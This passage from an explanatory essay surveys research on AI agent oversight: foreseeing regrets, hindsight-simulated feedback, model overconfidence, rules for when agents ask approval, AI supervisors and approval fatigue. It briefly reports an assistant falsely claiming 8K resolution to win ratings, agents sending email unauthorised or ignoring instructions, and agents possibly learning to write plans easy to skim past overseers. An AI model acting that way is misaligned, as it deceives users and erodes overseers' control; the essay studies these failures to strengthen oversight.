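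| Failures per plan | Immediate | Latent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no checks | 1.75 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5.4, self-critique | 1.22 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4, foresight | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no checks | 2.64 | 1.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, self-critique | 1.90 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, foresight | 0.54 | 0.30 |

Foresight cut immediate failures by 73% to 80% and latent failures by 69% to 72% in these two models. Self-critique cut total failures by just over 40%. It did about as well as foresight on latent failures, cutting them by 64% and 75%, so foresight's advantage was almost entirely in immediate failures.

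A further experiment with GPT-5.4 helps explain this advantage. When the model only tracked the state of the kitchen, immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan, but latent failures didn't fall. When it only checked for hazards, latent failures halved, while immediate failures barely changed. Foresight combines the two and lets the model consider one action at a time, which is probably easier than finding every mistake in a finished plan.

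The comparison isn't entirely fair to the other methods, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did more reasoning when they used foresight. GPT-5.4 ran at high effort instead of low, and Claude had extended thinking turned on. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 kept the same settings throughout. Foresight cut their immediate failures by 45% and 66%, but their latent failures by only 26%. These results may better reflect the effect of the prompt itself, though these two models may also have been less able to use it.

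The foresight prompt also mentions some of the hazards in the test, including the cutting board. The self-critique prompt does much the same, so this doesn't favour either method, but the models were partly working from a checklist. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for Premise 1, that the important regrets are foreseeable. An agent planning the merge would have to identify the name-matching problem on its own, unless someone had already listed it.

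Letting the agent learn from errors as it goes is not a good substitute for listing possible harms first. When GPT-5.4 acted one step at a time and saw each result, immediate failures fell to 0.06 per plan. But latent failures rose to 1.98, because nothing in the kitchen showed that anything was wrong and the extra actions created more chances for a hazard.

### Rewarding advice that people endorse later

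Developers can also train a model on simulated consequences, so that it learns to give better advice without running simulations when it answers. Many AI companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. But people usually rate an answer before they know how things will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that the rating then depends on the person's prediction of the outcome, which the AI can influence. For example, a shopping assistant can earn a high rating by telling a customer that a television has 8K resolution when it doesn't.

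Their alternative is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). After the conversation, an AI model simulates what the customer does and what happens next. In this example, the customer buys the television and finds that the picture isn't 8K. The evaluator sees this outcome before rating the assistant. The simulation doesn't rely on what the assistant claimed, so the assistant can't improve its rating by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, because its mistakes don't depend on those claims either.

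Researchers trained two versions of a small chatbot, one on immediate feedback and one on feedback given with hindsight, using another AI model in place of human evaluators. Then 200 people each used one of the versions to choose products with hidden features. They rated the chatbot right after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

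| | Immediate feedback (RLHF) | Simulated hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value of a decision was −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirements, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. The regret rate was how often buyers chose to return what they had bought.

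The chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, so a company that looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that gave better advice. For the same reason, a company that trains an AI to list regrets should ask overseers to rate the lists only after they learn how the merges turned out.

However, the user study measured only regret about purchases people had made. People who bought nothing received no further information, so they never learned whether they had missed a suitable product. A chatbot that talked people out of good purchases would have had a low regret rate. If a company trained an adviser this way and simulated only the merges that overseers approved, the adviser could learn that cancelling is always safe. The simulation would also have to include the benefits lost when overseers cancelled a merge.

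A purchase is also much easier to simulate than a merge. The researchers knew whether a television had 8K resolution because they had a table of every product's features, but nobody has a table of how each merge will turn out. A simulator that wrongly assumed most merges were sound would reward an adviser for recommending approval, even though the adviser could not influence the simulator.

### When the probabilities are wrong

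An agent that has listed every important harm still needs to know how likely each one is. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts to write short programs. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1, and the researchers chose tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of succeeding at each one. The model estimated its chance of success on each contract, then accepted or declined it.

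Every model was overconfident, but their decisions were roughly rational given their estimates. They mostly accepted contracts when their confidence was above a certain level and declined them otherwise, with some aversion to risk. So an agent might weigh the merge's gains and losses sensibly and still make a bad decision because it started with the wrong probability.

Some models did better after failing. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no profit. But Barkan and colleagues found that the models that improved did so mainly by declining more often, not by getting much better at predicting which tasks they could do.

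Later coding agents were also overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each finished solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% on average, but the true success rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% against a true rate of 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%.

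Kaddour and colleagues also asked the reviewing agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate, which is close to asking for a list of harms. This reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points, but the reason differed between models. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points for work that succeeded and 12 for work that failed, so it became more pessimistic without getting better at recognising bad work. Gemini lowered its estimates by 5 points for successful work and 18 for failed work, and Claude by 8 and 16. The larger drops for failed work are encouraging, but with only 100 tasks they could be due to chance.

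The two effects differ greatly in value for the merge. Suppose an agent can decide for itself and assigns each of 100 merges a 98% chance of being sound, but only 85 are. It approves them all, and the company gains 2,500.

- If a list of harms lowers every estimate to 90%, the agent tests all the merges, and the company gains 5,500.
- If the list instead draws attention to 20 merges that match customers by name alone, and 12 of the 15 faulty merges are among those 20, the agent can test the 20 and approve the rest. The company then gains 6,700.

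As with premortems, lowering confidence helps only where it was too high. If 98 of the 100 merges had been sound, testing them all would have cost the company 2,200 more than approving them all. A company can also use the agent's record to lower every estimate, without a list of harms. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a simple statistical correction based on actual results improved the accuracy of the original estimates much more than the search for bugs did.

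The list can be more useful when it identifies a specific problem. In one task, an agent had added a field to the data that a library website requests. The ordinary reviewer found the change reasonable and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer that searched for bugs gave it 25%, because it noticed that another part of the program would leave the field out of the response. The change failed. A person could have checked that objection without trusting either percentage.

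Asking for the list before the reviewer sees the agent's work may also help. For all three models, estimates based only on the task and the existing code separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished work did, although these differences could also be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from what makes the task difficult. An AI adviser could therefore read the two databases and list the likely problems before it reads the agent's plan for merging them.

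The extra checking in the search for bugs raised the cost per task to $0.52, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that average task success across five models fell from 28.6% to 27.0% when prompts asked agents for more elaborate estimates of their own uncertainty. These drawbacks would be acceptable before an irreversible merge, but hard to justify for the many routine steps that an agent can easily undo.

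## Deciding which AI actions a person should approve

An agent that is about to merge two databases can wait for a person's approval. But an agent that answers email, orders supplies and edits files may take dozens of actions an hour, and stopping for approval before each one might save its user little effort. Someone has to decide which actions are worth an interruption, and a reasonable starting point is how much the user would regret it if the agent went ahead alone.

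### Regret over an email that was fine

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech five everyday tasks to do with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, change files and send messages. After each task, the students rated the agent on five-point scales and described what seemed most confusing or risky.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
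|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing anyone a draft. All 20 students objected, although most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, in which users regret that an agent did something they would not have authorised, even when the result is acceptable. Eight students had a milder version of this reaction in the scheduling task, where they were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their folder.

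Most of the regrets discussed so far concern outcomes, such as lost records or a missed gain, but a list that covers only bad outcomes would miss delegation regret, which concerns authority. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review because they might have wanted to add or remove something. An overseer could feel the same after approving "merge the databases" and learning that the agent had also deleted the originals, even if the merge was sound.

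High stakes alone didn't make students want the agent to ask for their approval. Submitting the wrong assignment could have lowered their grade, yet that was the task where they least wanted to be asked. The agent only named the right file, and the student could check it before submitting anything.

The study is small, and all the students used the same agent and did the tasks in the same order. The email differed from the other tasks in several ways at once: nobody could unsend it, another person would read it, and it could embarrass the student. It also had the lowest rating for success, so some of the distrust may have been about the writing. Pochampally and colleagues inferred the students' regret from their comments, not from ratings.

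### A rule for when to ask

The computer scientist Eric Horvitz argued in 1999 that software should weigh the expected cost of acting against the cost of deferring to the user. For an agent, this could become a simple rule. It should ask if the product of these three numbers is greater than the cost of interrupting:

- the chance that the user would object to the action
- the harm that would remain after the user had undone whatever they could
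- the chance that the user, when asked, would notice the problem

The table applies the rule to four actions, with invented numbers. The user would object to 5% of each kind of action, always notices a problem when asked, and loses $1 worth of time and concentration per interruption.

| Action | Harm if nobody fixes it | Share the user can undo | Harm that remains | Expected loss | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
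| Rewrite files that have a version history | $1,000 | 99% | $10 | $0.50 | No |
| Order a returnable chair | $300 | 95% | $15 | $0.75 | No |
| Email a client | $100 | 0% | $100 | $5.00 | Yes |
| Buy a non-refundable flight | $300 | 0% | $300 | $15.00 | Yes |

Only the email needs approval, even though the stakes are ten times as high for the files. Whether other people will see an action matters for much the same reason as whether it can be undone. A user can restore a file but can't make a client forget a price they shouldn't have seen, and an apology may draw more attention to it. Saving the email as a draft would do no harm. Stakes still matter, though. Nobody can unsend a thank-you note either, but if a bad one does only $2 of harm, the expected loss is 10 cents.

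Coding agents already sort actions in roughly this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets the agent edit files inside a project without a check, because version control makes the edits easy to review. A separate model checks most actions that could have wider effects, including shell commands and web requests. In most of the dangerous actions it missed, this model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

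An agent that estimates the chance of an objection could make the same mistake, and would then fail to ask for approval exactly when it was stretching its instructions. It seems safer to also require the agent to ask whenever an action is hard to undo and the instructions don't clearly cover it, regardless of the calculation's result.

Suppose the merge has a 5% chance of being faulty and the overseer can only approve or cancel it. If the overseer would spot half of the faulty merges, asking saves 0.05 × 0.5 × 400 = 10 on average. If they would also mistakenly cancel one in 20 sound merges, asking loses 0.95 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.75 on average. Asking is then worthwhile only if the loss from interrupting the overseer is less than the difference, 5.25. Asking an overseer who can't tell faulty merges from sound ones has no benefit, however serious the decision is.

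### Agents that learn when to ask

The rule needs probabilities, which an agent in an unfamiliar situation may not have. Most learning algorithms estimate them by trying every action, which works only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. If one of two untested actions leads to permanent success and the other to permanent failure, an agent that learns only by trying has no safe way to find out which is which.

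In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent can ask a mentor to show it what they would do in the current situation. The agent's score is its chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step, calculated by multiplying its chances at each step. This standard is demanding because an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps.

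Their first result is negative. If the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks less and less often will, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always have avoided one. To do better, the agent needs two assumptions:

- What the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, the loss of safety is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.
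- The mentor's behaviour belongs to a known family of rules that is simple enough to learn from examples.

The algorithm predicts what the mentor would do, then looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor took that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the algorithm requests help from the mentor. Otherwise it acts on its prediction. It also occasionally requests help at random to improve its predictions. Plaut and colleagues prove that as the number of steps grows, the algorithm's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it requests help falls towards zero.

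An agent could also avoid catastrophe by never doing anything useful. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, therefore extended the guarantee to rewards. They define regret as the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same place. An agent that cancels every merge accumulates regret if the mentor would have run some of them. The average regret per step also falls towards zero.

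However, the need for help may fall very slowly. The proven limit on the number of questions grows in proportion to *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, this limit would let the agent ask for help on 10% of a million steps with two features and on 53% with ten. An agent might ask less often, but most real situations have far more than ten features.

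The guarantee also requires the agent to measure similarity perfectly, which nobody knows how to do reliably. An agent might treat two databases as familiar because their columns have the usual names, and overlook that they have no customer numbers in common. The agent asks about anything unfamiliar, even when the action is reversible, so it could interrupt the overseer about a harmless new file format. It is also only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor. If the mentor approves bad merges out of habit, the agent will learn to run them. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

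A much simpler approach is to tell a model explicitly to quit when it lacks confidence. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, gave 12 language models this instruction. Average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. The approach has no mathematical guarantee, and someone still has to decide what happens to the tasks the model abandons.

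### An AI supervisor that can step in

A company could also have a second AI watch the agent and step in when necessary. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested five models as supervisors in the simulated back office of an online shop, where AI agents issued refunds, cancelled orders, adjusted stock and sent email. The supervisor saw each irreversible action before it ran and could replace one action per run. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success, but the supervisor didn't know which.

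To score an intervention, the researchers restored the shop to the moment before it, took the replacement action and let the agent continue from there in five separate runs. They did the same with the agent's original action and subtracted its success rate from the replacement's, so supervisors got no credit for runs that would have recovered anyway. They also deducted 5 points for each intervention. A supervisor therefore lost points for breaking a run that would have succeeded and gained none for letting a mistake through.

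| Supervisor | Net score | Gain in success on failing runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | +43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | +35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | +32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | +30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

All five supervisors stepped in on at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, but this raised the success rate by less than half. They seem to have been better at recognising problems than at choosing how to respond. The false alarms did almost no damage because the agents usually still completed the task, but an unnecessary intervention halfway through a merge could do more harm.

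The results also depend on the unusually high share of failing runs. If only 5% of runs were heading for failure, and each false alarm deducted 5 points but did no other harm, Gemini 3.8 Flash would still gain about 1.7 points per run at the rates in the table, but GPT-6 Luna would lose about 0.1. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 good runs, so they are too uncertain to rank these models. Even so, a company should test a supervisor on a realistic mix of good and failing runs before relying on it.

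Canale and Soulis also gave four of the supervisors the complete record of each failed run and asked for the one action that would have fixed it. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 when it supervised the same runs live. The other three showed no clear difference. When supervising live, GPT-6.1 Sol tended to step in early and make the agent read a document or an order, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterward. A model that explains past failures well may therefore be a poor choice for writing warnings. Timing probably matters too, since "Check the backup" is more useful just before the agent deletes anything than at the start of the merge.

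### Setting conditions before the agent starts

Checking actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up gradually. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal is reasonable, because the time is already taken or the topic is minor. But over a week the refusals fall mostly on students, who tend to ask at short notice, and she considers mentoring students an important duty. She might have approved every refusal individually and still regretted their combined effect.

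They propose that the person in charge set out the agent's conditions before it starts, inspect what it did afterwards and then revise them. The conditions are of four kinds, which for the merge might be:

- Purpose: produce one correct record for each customer.
- Limits: delete nothing until someone has restored the backup.
- Considerations: some customers have two accounts on purpose, and losing one is worse than keeping a duplicate.
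- Triggers for asking: stop if the databases have no customer number in common, or if more than 1% of the matches depend on names alone.

A list of foreseeable regrets is a good starting point for setting the conditions. The company can write the list once for all its merges, when nobody is in a hurry, and turn each regret into a limit or a trigger. The most important limits have to be in place from the start, because revising the conditions later won't undo a merge that has already destroyed records.

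Baum and colleagues also argue that whoever sets the conditions must answer for what the agent does, even if they aren't at fault, because they could have taken precautions. This would change delegation regret. A user who wrote "you may send routine replies" can't easily complain that the agent had no authority to send one, though they may regret writing the rule so loosely.

Their account is philosophical, and they did not test it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) provide some evidence that people already work this way. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, they interviewed 17 developers about the coding agents they use. The developers set limits beforehand, such as lists of things the agent must never delete, and worked out plans with the agent before it wrote any code. But several felt they had little control over what it did, and one said it sometimes ignored instructions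 and went off on a tangent. This is another reason to have separate software enforce the limits, as with Doshi and colleagues' calendar agent.

### Approval by habit

The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and they took shortcuts when reviewing the results. They assumed it had done what its plan said, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed its summaries, and trusted it most when they knew least about the subject. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers.

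Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with time. An agent produces more plans and logs than anyone can read, so people develop approval fatigue and stop paying attention to what they approve. They also do less of the work themselves and gradually lose the skills they need to notice a mistake. The paper summarizes this as "oversight degrades the overseer". If a company then trains its agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to write plans that are easy to skim. This is a position paper that draws on other people's research, and it isn't independent of the developer study because Passi is an author of both.

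Approval fatigue can be severe. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced one request in each session, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

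Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers might have been more careful with their own code. But a catch rate this low still changes the rule for when to ask. If users noticed only 13.6% of bad emails to clients, asking would prevent an average loss of 68 cents, less than the $1 interruption. At a 5% catch rate, even asking about the non-refundable flight would prevent an average loss of only 75 cents. The expected losses from not asking are as large as before, so the agent shouldn't simply send the email and buy the flight. The company needs to make fewer requests so that people read them properly, or use a control that doesn't depend on their attention. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, which would include the merge.

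The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A plan may contain more to disagree with than a single command, but the rejection rate suggests that people don't approve everything by reflex. A regret list would probably get more attention beside a plan than beside a command that follows dozens of others.

### A list for a tired overseer

For a regret list to survive approval fatigue, most actions must never produce one. Software can allow reversible actions, block forbidden ones and let an automated check handle much of the rest. If an overseer has 40 minutes a week for approvals, 40 requests get one minute each, while four get ten. For the merge, the list could then be short and specific:

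- You authorised a merge. This plan also deletes the old accounts, and nobody has restored the backup.
- The databases have no customer number in common. Of the 20 earlier merges like this, 4 were faulty.
- Cancelling a sound merge would lose 100. Testing it first would lose 30.

The top line compares what the overseer agreed to with what the agent is about to do because of delegation regret. The software could also lock the approve button until someone has restored the backup. If the same line appears every week, the company should turn it into a permanent limit and remove it from the list. Small actions that matter only in total, such as the secretary's refusals, belong in a weekly review, where the overseer can see the pattern.

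Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether overseers catch them. The company could occasionally submit a fake merge that contains a serious fault and that the software would never carry out. This would measure the catch rate that the rule for asking requires, and show whether it falls during a long shift. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring can become workplace surveillance, so the company should use the results to schedule breaks and rotate staff, not to rank employees. If overseers still miss most of the planted faults when they see only four lists a week, the company should stop relying on their approval and require a test of every merge that can't be reversed.
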